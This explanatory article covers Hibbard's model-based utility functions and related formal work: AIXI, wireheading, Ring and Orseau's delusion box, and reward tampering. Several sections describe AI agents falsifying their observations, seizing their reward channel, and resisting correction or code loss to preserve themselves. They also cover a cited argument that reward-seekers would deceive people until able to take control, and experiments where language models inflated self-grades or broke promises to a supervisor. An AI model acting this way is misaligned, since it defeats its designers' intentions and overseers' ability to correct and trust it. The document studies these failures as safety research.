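# Model-based utility functions and formal ethical AI frameworks of the early 2010s

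## What are model-based utility functions, and where did the idea come from?

A model-based utility function gives an artificial agent a goal by scoring the world as represented in a model the agent learns from experience. In much of the earlier theory, the score came directly from the agent's inputs, either as a reward signal or as some pattern in its sensor data. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed the change in 2011 because an agent scored on its inputs can do very well by tampering with them.

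The idea came from introspection. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) considers whether the family dogs are happy while they are out of sight. They are probably in the kitchen and, since they are making no sound, probably resting, so Hibbard judges them reasonably happy. This judgement rests on a mental model shaped by past observations rather than on seeing the dogs. Someone who valued only the sight of contented dogs could settle for a recording, but Hibbard cares about the dogs themselves and so has a reason to avoid anything that would make the model less accurate about them. Watching a film on television does not change Hibbard's beliefs about the dogs, because Hibbard knows that the images are make-believe.

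Some existing systems already had goals of this kind. A self-driving car of the period planned its route on an internal map, and its engineers could state the goal in terms of the map because they had mostly built it. Hibbard's proposal concerned agents that have to learn a model nobody has designed. The designers of such an agent must specify what it should value before the model exists, and some procedure must later match that specification to the right structure in the model.

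### Agents, histories and expected utility

Hibbard took the mathematical setting from Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who had developed a general theory of rational agents. At each time step, the agent sends an action a to the environment (everything outside the agent) and receives an observation o. The full sequence so far, h = (a1, o1, ..., at, ot), is called the interaction history and is the agent's only evidence about the environment. The agent does not know how the environment works, so it assigns a probability ρ(o | ha) to observing o next if it takes action a after history h. A utility function u assigns every history a number between 0 and 1.

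Since the agent cannot be sure what an action will bring about, it calculates the action's expected value by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a police robot that sees a gunman aiming at a victim. The designers have scored nine outcomes, from 0 if both people die to 1 if both escape unhurt. They give more weight to the victim, so a dead gunman and an unhurt victim score 0.8, while the reverse scores only 0.2. If the robot fires, there is a 0.7 probability of that 0.8 outcome, which contributes 0.56, and a 0.18 probability of a wounded gunman and an unhurt victim (utility 0.9), which contributes 0.162. Five less likely outcomes add 0.042, for a total of 0.764. If the robot holds its fire, the victim dies with probability 0.7 (utility 0.2), is wounded with probability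 0.2 (utility 0.6) and escapes unhurt with probability 0.1 (utility 1). That total is only 0.36, so the robot fires.

Most choices have effects over many steps. The agent therefore adds up future utilities as well, and multiplies each by a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 counts as 0.9 one step ahead and 0.81 two steps ahead. Two equations define the whole calculation:

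v(h) = u(h) + γ · max over a of v(ha)

v(ha) = sum over o of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here ha is the history h followed by action a, and hao is ha followed by observation o. The first equation adds the current utility to the discounted value of the best available action. The second averages value over the possible observations. Each equation refers to the other, so together they define a tree of possible futures. Hibbard compares this tree to a giant chess game in which the agent and the environment take turns. The agent chooses the action with the highest value at the root of the tree.

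One number per history may look too crude to carry an ethical view. Hibbard's answer is a result that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences among lotteries, that is, among sets of outcomes with probabilities attached, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
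- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, does not overturn a preference.

If preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function whose expected values rank the options in the same order. Hibbard argues that an agent needs only completeness and transitivity to choose at all, because without them it may have no most preferred action. A utility function can also encode moral rules, by assigning lower utility to a history according to how many rules the agent breaks in it and how serious they are. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists but doesn't show designers how to write one.

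### AIXI

The equations do not specify where the probabilities come from. Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that maximises reward, gets them by considering every program that could be producing its observations. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces this approach to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's advice to favour the simple ones. In AIXI, a program of length n bits starts with weight 2 to the power −n, so each extra bit halves the weight. If only two programs, of 10 and 12 bits, still fit the history, the shorter one has four times the weight of the longer. If they disagree about the next observation, AIXI gives the shorter program's prediction a probability of 80%.

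AIXI's utility u(h) is its latest reward, a number r between 0 and 1 that comes with the ordinary information in each observation. The agent therefore receives its measure of success through the same channel as everything else it observes, which is the source of the problem that researchers worked on in 2011.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. Hibbard points out that agents that start out knowing a good deal about Earth would beat AIXI here, and that nobody should want to ride in a car that AIXI drives. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation requires knowing which programs will eventually output the right observations and which will run forever, and Alan Turing proved that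 no general procedure can decide this. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists uncomputability as the model's major drawback. The drawback matters less for the study of goals, because theorists can still prove things about AIXI, and if AIXI misbehaves, nobody can blame a lack of intelligence.

### Four things a utility function can measure

Consider a robot that minds two dogs while their owner is out. Its designers might attach utility to any of four things.

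| What utility depends on | Form | The robot scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | u(h) = the latest reward r | the owner's remote control sends a high number |
| Observation histories | u(h) = g(o1, ..., ot) | the camera picture shows two dogs lying quietly |
| The learned model | an average of u(h, z) over the model's possible internal state histories z, weighted by their probabilities | the model makes it probable that the dogs are content |
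| The true state of the world | a function of the state itself | the dogs are content |

Reward is a special case of observation, since the number r is part of what the agent observes. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyses a goal-seeking agent that belongs in the second row, because its utility is 1 at the step when its observations meet the goal and 0 otherwise. The model-based function in the third row also depends on actions, because the robot learns its model from both its actions and its observations. Hibbard calls this a critical difference. If the robot has covered its own camera, for example, the history includes that action, which affects how much the robot can infer about the dogs from the picture.

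The last row is what the owner actually wants, but no agent can compute it because, as Hibbard points out, agents have no direct access to their environments. Suppose the robot is in the hall and hears silence. The dogs may be asleep in the kitchen, or they may have slipped out through the garden gate ten minutes ago. The robot's interaction history is the same in both cases, and any program inside the robot has only that history to work from, so it must return the same number for both. A utility over the true state would have to return different numbers. AIXI can't be computed for a different reason: its history does determine which action is best, but no program can work it out. The robot's history lacks the information needed to determine the answer. The robot can go and look in the kitchen, but something will always remain out of view.

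Hibbard therefore treats the learned model as the best available substitute for the world, so a mistake in the model becomes a mistake in the goal. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) argues that this is acceptable because an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways first. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself in the head while trying to dry its hair.

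### From the rat's lever to the 2015 book

The word "wireheading" goes back to rats with wires in their brains. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds used a hand-held button to give a rat quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode as it moved about an open enclosure, and the rat kept returning to the spot where the last burst had come. Tests in a box with a lever followed, and Olds and Milner (1954) published the result that December in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. Hibbard recounts that rats went to great lengths to press the lever or to avoid pressing it, depending on where the wire ended. Rats could now get a signal that normally accompanies eating and mating without doing either, and in later experiments they chose the current over food to the point of starvation.

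Hutter raised a related worry about machines in the 2005 book on AIXI and in the article *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, warning that a sufficiently intelligent agent could increase its rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening its human teachers. Hutter was more hopeful about direct tampering. Where reward serves survival, AIXI would probably leave its own reward signal alone, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had instead argued before the 2011 papers that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to a 2020 entry on the forum LessWrong.

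Hibbard's own 2001 paper had proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language and use it as reinforcement. Hibbard later conceded that such a machine might alter people to make them express more happiness. A 2008 essay came closer to model-based utility, describing machines that first learn to recognise humans and their emotions and then keep relearning. Hibbard cites it as a forerunner of the idea.

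The immediate prompt was a conference on artificial general intelligence in Mountain View, California, on 3–6 August 2011. Three papers at the conference applied Hutter's mathematics to agents that defeat their designers' intentions. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents that can rewrite their own code. In a companion paper, Ring and Orseau introduced the delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its observations with ones of its choice, and argued that three of four kinds of agent would use it. In *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey argued that reward-maximising agents will change their surroundings to collect reward, whether or not they achieve what people wanted.

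Hibbard submitted *Model-based Utility Functions* on 1 September, less than four weeks after the conference closed, and the journal accepted it in April 2012. In another 2012 paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, he widened the aim to include how an agent could safely learn human values. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* combined these papers with new material. After the publisher of an earlier book charged more than $100 a copy, he put this one online for free in November 2014 and revised it in November 2015.

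### Equations for machines that do not exist

These works are "formal ethical AI frameworks" in the sense that they describe AI behaviour with equations. Hibbard opens the book by claiming that researchers can define the behaviour of future AI systems by equations before anyone builds them, and can use the equations to describe harmful behaviour and propose designs that avoid it. For instance, self-delusion means that, after history h, some action a that falsifies the agent's observations has a higher value v(ha) than any honest alternative. To rule this out, a designer has to find a utility function that reverses this inequality. Hibbard describes much of the earlier writing on AI ethics as closely reasoned but not mathematical, and notes that a 2005 symposium on machine ethics did include mathematics but dealt almost entirely with systems that reason by logic rather than systems that learn.

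The computer scientist Michael Littman thought such work was premature, like engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. An interviewer raised this objection with Hibbard in *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2015 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Hibbard answered that the first car engineers already knew cars would carry human bodies at speed, along with a concentrated store of energy. Accidents with horse carriages had shown what speed does to bodies, and everyone knew that fuel burns. He added that the equations cover any agent that can choose consistently among outcomes, whatever its internal design.

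That is a fair answer about dangers, which may follow from maximisation itself, but it is less convincing about remedies. A model-based utility function works only if designers can pick out the right thing inside a learned model. That depends on how the model represents the world, which is the sort of engineering detail Littman had in mind. The equations also idealise the agent. Hibbard acknowledges that they place it outside its environment, where nothing can damage it or read its code, and give it enough computing power to finish every calculation within a single time step.

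## Why would an agent deceive its own senses?

An agent whose utility depends on its observations can raise that utility by improving the world or by falsifying the observations. In 2011 Ring and Orseau asked which an ideally intelligent agent would choose. They started with an ordinary design mistake. If engineers want a robot to explore and reward it for moving forward without hitting anything, it will soon learn to turn in circles instead. A better measure could fix that. Ring and Orseau were more concerned with agents that can alter their own observations, because then even a good measure fails.

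### The delusion box

Their thought experiment splits the environment into an inner environment, which is the world the designers care about, and a delusion box that sits between it and the agent. Each action has two parts, a = (d, a′). The part a′ goes to the inner environment, which responds with a true observation o′. The part d is a program that the box runs on o′, and the agent receives only the result:

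o = d(o′)

At the start, d leaves every observation as it is.

The robot that minds two dogs could send a program that changes a reward of 0.3 from the owner's remote control to 1 and leaves the camera picture alone. It could also send one that replaces the picture with a recording of sleeping dogs. Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read d, the program the robot sends. In practice, the box might be a photograph taped over the lens or a change to the software that reads the remote control. Ring and Orseau think any intelligent agent in the real world will probably find such a shortcut, because it will have a lot of control over its immediate surroundings.

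### Four agents and what the box offers them

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight future steps. All four choose actions with the recursive value equations, but a more general weighting rule replaces the fixed discount γ.

| Agent | Utility of a history h | Weight on future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the latest reward r, between 0 and 1 | equal for every step up to m steps ahead, then zero |
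| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0; the goal can be met only once | halves with each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | the same as for the reinforcement-learning agent |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), so less probable histories score higher | all on the step exactly m steps ahead |

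The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It does not know for certain that the box exists, so it has to weigh a gamble. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects from honest work. Its expected reward per step is then bounded as follows:

value of using the box ≥ P · 1

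value of declining ≤ P · r + (1 − P) · 1

Both bounds are unfavourable to the box because they assume that, if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing and honest work earns a perfect reward. Using the box is still worth more when P > rP + 1 − P, which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.8 the threshold is about 0.83, so at P = 0.9 the box is worth at least 0.90 and honest work at most 0.82. Increasing the reward for honest work only raises the threshold. The agent needs to be 67% sure the box exists at r = 0.5 and 99% sure at r = 0.99, but the threshold stays below certainty unless honest work already earns the maximum reward.

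The goal-seeking agent may cheat because faking success can be faster than achieving it. Suppose the robot's goal is a picture of both dogs in their baskets. The box can show that picture on the next step, while coaxing the dogs into their baskets takes five steps. Since weight halves with each step, the faked picture is worth at least P/2 and the real one at most 1/32, so the robot uses the box once P exceeds 1/16. In general, the threshold is 2 to the power (f − l), where f is the number of steps needed to fake success and l is the number needed to achieve it. If faking saves no time, the agent has no reason to cheat under this argument.

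The prediction-seeking agent seeks observations it can predict. A good predictor makes roughly −log ρ(q) errors before it has learned an environment q, because each error rules out at least half of the remaining weight. If the true environment has a prior weight ρ(q) of 2^−1000, that means about 1,000 errors. The environments that contain a delusion box have a larger combined weight, perhaps 2^−20, so about 20 errors are enough to convince the agent that some such box exists. It can then program the box to output the same thing forever and predict every observation correctly, having learned almost nothing else about the world.

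The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive. ρ(h) is the combined prior weight of all the environments that could have produced the history, and the agent lowers it by making observations that rule environments out. The output of its own program d gives it no new information. With the box running, ρ(h) cannot fall below the combined weight of the environments that contain a box (2 to the power −20 in the example), but the agent can push ρ(h) down towards 2 to the power −1000 by studying the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", which leaves room for occasional use. Their argument covers an optimal version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly.

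That conclusion also depends on d being a deterministic program. If the box could generate random noise, it would give the agent an endless supply of improbable observations. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-style agents, shows this weakness in a small grid world with a noise source next to the starting point. Two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise. A third, which valued only changes in its own beliefs, ignored the noise and explored normally. Later knowledge-seeking designs took the same approach.

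Ring and Orseau suggested that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard thought its utility function was too specialised, since people will want agents to do many things besides learn, and an agent that cares only about knowledge has no particular reason to do them. He looked for a remedy for self-deception that would suit a wide variety of goals.

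Self-delusion also has different consequences for the other three agents. A reinforcement-learning agent can alter the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it still sees the world clearly. Ring and Orseau compare it with a human drug user, except that it keeps its ability to reason. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observations themselves, so they can no longer see the world.

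### How much the arguments prove

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", which Hibbard notes are written formally but are not complete proofs. The largest gap is the assumption that the agent has already explored enough for P to be as high as the argument requires. Hibbard's restatement likewise assumes that exploration pushes P arbitrarily close to 1. But an agent that maximises reward explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward. If the robot settles early into a routine that earns 0.8, it may never collect the evidence that would take P past 0.83. The box also takes no resources to run, and the agents at this stage are immortal, so they risk nothing by using it.

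The arguments don't depend on AIXI's particular way of weighting programs. Hibbard points out that they still apply if the agent replaces its many candidate programs with the single most probable model. Learning a model therefore doesn't by itself prevent self-deception if utility still comes from the observations.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a stricter proof under stronger assumptions. It supposes that some manipulating action is available in every state and always produces a reward of 1, while honest actions produce at most r on average, with r below 1. With a discount γ, manipulating forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), while one honest step followed by the best possible future is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, whatever the discount, so with r = 0.8 each honest step reduces the agent's return by at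 least 0.2. An agent that finds the optimal policy will therefore always manipulate, but the proof depends on the assumption that manipulation is certain to work.

### Agents that can lose their own code

In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau give the agent something to lose. They place its program inside the inner environment, where the environment can read and overwrite it, and have an infinitely fast outside device run whatever program it finds there. Each action now includes a proposal for the agent's next program, and each observation includes the program that the environment actually returns. An agent is mortal in this setting because it can lose the code that pursues its utility. (Whether an agent would choose to change its own purpose is a separate question, taken up later.)

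As a standard of comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets utility 1 whenever its code is the same as at the start and 0 otherwise. Such an agent can become extremely timid. For example, an environment might delete the agent's program for one step, then restore it, whenever the agent chooses action 0. Once the agent considers this pattern probable enough, it will never choose action 0 again, so it will never find out whether the punishment has stopped.

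Ring and Orseau's main result is that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like the survival agent. They argue this for a special case in which the agent's code is either the original or a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. The agent can also still see the true state of its environment, since the box only has to alter its reward. The box supplies a reward of 1 at every step while the original code runs and 0 if the simpleton replaces it, which matches the survival agent's utility function. Once the dog-minding robot controlled its own reward, the dogs would therefore matter to it only if they threatened its hardware.

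This result depends heavily on the choice of simpleton, the program that replaces the agent's code. If the simpleton left the box running with its output fixed at 1, the rewards would keep coming after the original code had gone, and the two utility functions would no longer match. Ring and Orseau believe the result has a more general meaning. Even without an exact match, an agent with a secret supply of maximum reward has reason to protect whatever keeps the supply going. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar argument about future AI. Even the prospect of tampering with its reward later would give a reward-maximising system reasons to preserve itself and to deceive people now. Such a system might pursue its assigned rewards only to avoid suspicion until it could take control.

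The other agents face harder trade-offs. A goal-seeking agent needs to watch for danger, but it can't while the box replaces its observations. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then delude itself. The box is more attractive if pursuing the goal honestly is dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", because learning enough to stay alive means making prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since it needs intelligence to go on learning, but it doesn't become a survival agent. Preserving its code isn't enough to give it new knowledge, so it still has to interact with the world.

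### Dewey's objection to reward as a goal

The delusion box alters an agent's inputs, but an agent can also obtain undeserved reward while its senses are working correctly. The robot could take the remote control from its owner and press the highest number. The signal would be genuine and the camera would show what had happened, but the dogs might still be loose in the street.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) covers this wider class of behaviour. Dewey had in mind I. J. Good's theory of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines cleverer than people would repeatedly improve themselves, and their goals would then determine how human values fared. Dewey argues that reinforcement learning can define only one kind of goal in the real world, maximising expected reward. Designers may arrange for reward to arrive when the agent does what they want, but the agent's goal is still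 the reward, so it will get the reward by other means if it can. Dewey proposed an agent that instead learns the right utility function from evidence.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that an idealised agent can never determine what its rewards were for. When people send a large reward to indicate that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute that. Suppose the owner has always pressed 1 when the dogs were calm. "Reward follows calm dogs" and "reward follows the signal" fit the whole record equally well. Their predictions differ only when the signal arrives without calm dogs, and in that case the second predicts the reward correctly.

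When the system that delivers reward is more complex, an agent has more ways to tamper with it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes tampering with the program that computes reward from tampering with the feedback that trains or updates that program. In one hypothetical case, an agent has to learn whether its designers want rocks or diamonds. It finds that it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and preventing the designers from correcting it.

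### Planning for reward and learning from it

Both Dewey's argument and the delusion-box inequality concern agents that choose actions because they expect reward to follow. AIXI is such an agent by definition. *AIXIjs* gives a planning agent of this type a tile that lets it modify its own sensors, after which every observation carries a reward of about 10 to the power 16. In most of the program's other grids, an ordinary dispenser gives rewards of 100 at a time. The example shows the incentive clearly because this gap is so large, but it gives little evidence about cases where the rewards are closer.

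Engineers also use "reinforcement learning" for training methods that involve no such planning. In a policy-gradient method, the training algorithm adjusts a system's parameters to make the actions that preceded high reward more likely. The finished system need not represent reward at all. If the dog-minding robot earned its rewards by calming dogs, training strengthened the parts of it that led to calm dogs. It may later learn that a delusion box exists and have no inclination to use it. A planner that maximises reward would use the box as soon as it concluded that the box worked, even if it had never tried one.

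Falsification can still arise without planning if a system stumbles on it during training. Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to perform a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama's reward on a summarisation task rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward came from an outside measure. Some of the inflation was overconfidence, since self-grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on reward, compared with 0.92 when they determined it. The training algorithm reinforced high grades, so the model didn't need to work out in advance that cheating would pay off. Cheating didn't always replace doing the task, as Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

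Training that selects for high reward does not necessarily produce a system that wants reward. If reward always accompanies calm dogs, training selects equally for a system that wants calm dogs. But it is also too strong to say, as a general rule, that systems trained this way do not make reward their goal. A participant in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that this rule fails even for simple policy-gradient methods, because of meta-learning, in which training produces a system that itself contains a learning algorithm. What that inner algorithm pursues is a separate question.

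Experiments can now address this question directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 language model saved during training for capabilities, without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on synthetic documents that implied opposite facts. One set implied that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

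Setting the grader against the leadership matters because a model might otherwise follow the grader on the assumption that its developers wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary between kinds of task, and their measure does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. Still, the late version's choices depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward, as do those of Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent. Unlike the delusion box, the promise-keeping test gave the late version no opportunity to alter the grader.

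## How can utility be defined over a model the agent has yet to learn?

An agent needs a utility function from its first time step, but a model-based one refers to a model the agent has not yet learned. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In chess, the designers know the environment completely and can write the utility function in terms of it. If they know nothing about the environment, they cannot write a model-based function. Designers can't program a full model of the physical world, but they know it contains people, dogs and businesses, so they can at least write a specification such as "the dogs are settled".

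To compute utility, the agent first chooses the program that best explains its history, then calculates utility from the states that program may have passed through. This requires a procedure for matching the specification to the model, which is a separate problem.

### Choosing the most probable program

The first step is:

λ(h) = argmax over q of P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here q is a candidate program for the environment, which takes the agent's actions as input, produces observations, and may make random choices. P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in history h in response to the actions in h. As in AIXI, the prior probability ρ(q) is 2 to the power −|q|, where |q| is the program's length in bits. "Argmax" means the q with the largest product P(h | q) · ρ(q), and λ(h) is that program. The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, P(q | h) = P(h | q) · ρ(q) / P(h), and omits P(h)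 because it is the same for every program.

In Hibbard's example, the agent has two actions, a and b, and can observe 0 or 1. One candidate program, q, has no memory and ignores the actions. It outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. For the history h = (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1), P(h | q) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The actions add no factors because the agent chooses them.

The memoryless program can lose to one that simply lists the observations 1, 0, 1 and so produces them with probability 1. If the list program is two bits longer, its prior is a quarter as large. Taking the memoryless program's prior as 1, the list program wins with a prior times probability of 0.25, against 0.128. If it is three bits longer, it narrowly loses, by 0.125 to 0.128. Lists do worse as the history grows, because listing 100 observations adds about 100 bits to a program and so divides its prior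 by about 2^100. The memoryless program stays the same length, and if 80 of those observations are 1s, it gives the history a probability of about 2^−72. The rule therefore favours programs that capture a pattern over those that list the data.

### Averaging over hidden states

The second step gives the utility of a history:

u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Now q is the chosen program, and z is one possible sequence of its internal states. P(z | h, q) is the probability that q went through z, given the history h. u_q(h, z) is the utility of h and z together, once the matching procedure has connected the designers' specification to q's states.

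Hibbard's book gives a two-state program whose symbols have no assigned meaning. In this illustration, they describe the robot that minds two dogs. The dogs are either settled or unsettled, the robot can wait or give them a treat, and it hears either silence or noise. Each row below gives the probabilities of the next state and sound.

| Current state and action | Unsettled, noise | Unsettled, silence | Settled, noise | Settled, silence |
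|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsettled, robot waits | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unsettled, robot gives treat | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Settled, robot waits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Settled, robot gives treat | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The dogs start unsettled. The robot waits and hears silence, waits again and hears noise, then gives a treat and hears silence. Only two sequences of hidden states fit:

- Unsettled, unsettled, settled: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024.
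- Settled, unsettled, settled: 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Their sum, 0.224, is P(h | q). Dividing each by the sum gives P(z | h, q), which is about 0.107 for the first sequence and 0.893 for the second. If utility is the fraction of the three steps at which the dogs end up settled, the first sequence has utility 1/3 and the second 2/3. The utility of the history is then 0.107 × 1/3 + 0.893 × 2/3, or about 0.63. The robot can calculate this without ever finding out whether the dogs were settled during the first silence.

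### Why actions must count

The same table shows why utility has to depend on actions as well as observations. Suppose the dogs are unsettled, the robot acts, and it then hears silence. If it waited, the probability that the dogs have settled is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If it gave them a treat, the probability is 100%, because in this model dogs that stay unsettled after a treat always make a noise. A utility function of the sounds alone would have to score both cases the same.

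Actions that block the robot's senses, such as covering its own camera, also matter to utility. Hibbard argues that if u(h) did not depend on actions, the agent could not penalize possible futures in which it is unable to observe the environment. The next section covers whether that penalty is enough to stop an agent from deceiving itself.

### Learning first, valuing later

For the first M time steps, the agent follows a training utility function, u_T, which rewards it for carrying out a learning algorithm. Hibbard suggests that u_T could be −ρ(h), the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. At step M the agent switches to its mature utility function, the u(h) defined above. Designers might set M from experience with similar environments, or the agent might set it by checking how accurately its model predicts. Since most real environments require continued learning,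 Hibbard also allows the agent to alternate between the two functions after maturity, training more when its predictions get worse.

AIXI has no separate training phase. *From AGI to ASI* explains that it balances exploration against exploitation implicitly, because it starts out highly uncertain about its environment and plans with that uncertainty. An experiment that distinguishes two hypotheses can be worthwhile if the result would improve later choices. Hibbard's mature agent cannot compare rival models this way, because it has kept only one and plans as if it were true. It still has a reason to look in the kitchen, since its model leaves the dogs' state uncertain. But it has no reason to test whether the model itself is wrong, so its designers have to build in that motive separately.

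Hibbard acknowledges that a knowledge-seeking agent may take harmful actions during the training phase to achieve its goals, such as acquiring resources. The book's later design for learning human values therefore begins with an agent that learns a model but takes no actions.

The book also clears up an ambiguity in the 2012 equations. To plan, the agent must assign utilities to histories that have not happened yet, and the original notation leaves it unclear whether each imagined future gets its own best model. In the book, the agent learns a model λ(h_m) from its actual history h_m, then uses that model to predict and evaluate every longer history h. Utility therefore has two arguments, h_m and h. (The version for human values adds a third.)

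### From Turing machines to finite programs

AIXI's candidate programs run on a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Hibbard's 2012 paper uses two more limited kinds of model. A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states and a table of probabilities for which state follows each combination of state and action. The dog table is an example, although it is strictly a *partially observable* MDP because the robot cannot see the state directly. Such tables grow quickly, since 20 yes-or-no facts produce 2^20 states, more than a million. A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) instead gives each fact its own variable and a rule for how it depends on other variables, often only a few, so the same environment might need just 20 short rules.

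Hibbard relied on other researchers' methods for learning these models. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter (2011) called extracting suitable states from raw observations "an art" that took designers a lot of effort, and proposed a formal criterion so that a machine could search for them. In the 2012 equations, λ(h) determines the states along with the rest of the program.

By the time of the book, Hibbard preferred a third kind of model, the finite stochastic loop program. This is ordinary computer code that can generate truly random numbers, but its arrays have fixed sizes, its functions cannot call themselves, and the number of repetitions of each loop must be set before the loop starts. These restrictions put a fixed limit on its memory and guarantee that it always finishes. In principle, a program with n bits of memory is equivalent to an MDP with 2^n states, but it can be much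 shorter because it can express a regularity once and reuse it. For example, one rule about how dogs respond to treats can apply to two different dogs. Hibbard compares the search for short programs to the search for scientific laws.

The book's main argument for finite programs comes from physics. Seth Lloyd calculated that the observable universe can hold at most 10^120 bits, a limit that grows with the square of the universe's age. A limit of 10^124 bits would therefore remain valid for a trillion years. Hibbard concludes that theories of AI do not need infinite memory or the undecidable problems that come with it. The argument supports the claim that a finite program could describe any environment an agent will meet, but it does not help the agent find that program or store it in a memory that is only a small part of the universe.

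### What "finitely computable" means

The 2012 paper claims that u(h) is finitely computable, meaning that some procedure always produces its value and halts. This requires that the model be an MDP or a DBN, that the agent can find it by a finite computation (possibly an approximate one), and that the matching procedure always halts, even if it fails to find a match. The rest of the proof shows that the sum over z is finite, because a finite model has only finitely many internal histories of a given length.

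These conditions assume away much of the difficulty. The paper says that no known algorithm finds the best program λ(h), and suggests searching only programs up to some length. The book instead proves that a finite search is enough for finite loop programs. A program of n bits that lists the observations so far produces the history with probability 1, so its score P(h | q) · ρ(q) is 2^−n. Any program longer than n bits has a prior below 2^−n, and its score cannot exceed its prior because P(h | q) is at most 1. The agent therefore needs to check only the finitely many programs of n bits or fewer.

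There are about 2.5 × 10^30 strings of up to 100 bits, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 80 trillion years. Hibbard calls the search impractical because the time grows exponentially with the length of the history. The proof is a theoretical gain because it removes AIXI's problem with programs that never halt, but any actual agent would have to settle for a good model that might not be the best one.

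### What is lost by keeping one model

Hibbard notes that using only λ(h), the most probable model, follows Ockham's advice but ignores Epicurus's. Suppose the robot gives a 55% probability to a model in which silence means that the dogs are asleep, and 45% to one in which they have escaped. Staying in the hall is worth 1 if they are asleep and 0 if they have escaped, while checking the garden gate is worth 0.9 in either case. An agent that weighs both models values staying at 0.55 and checks the gate, whereas an agent that keeps only the more probable model values staying at 1 and remains in the hall.

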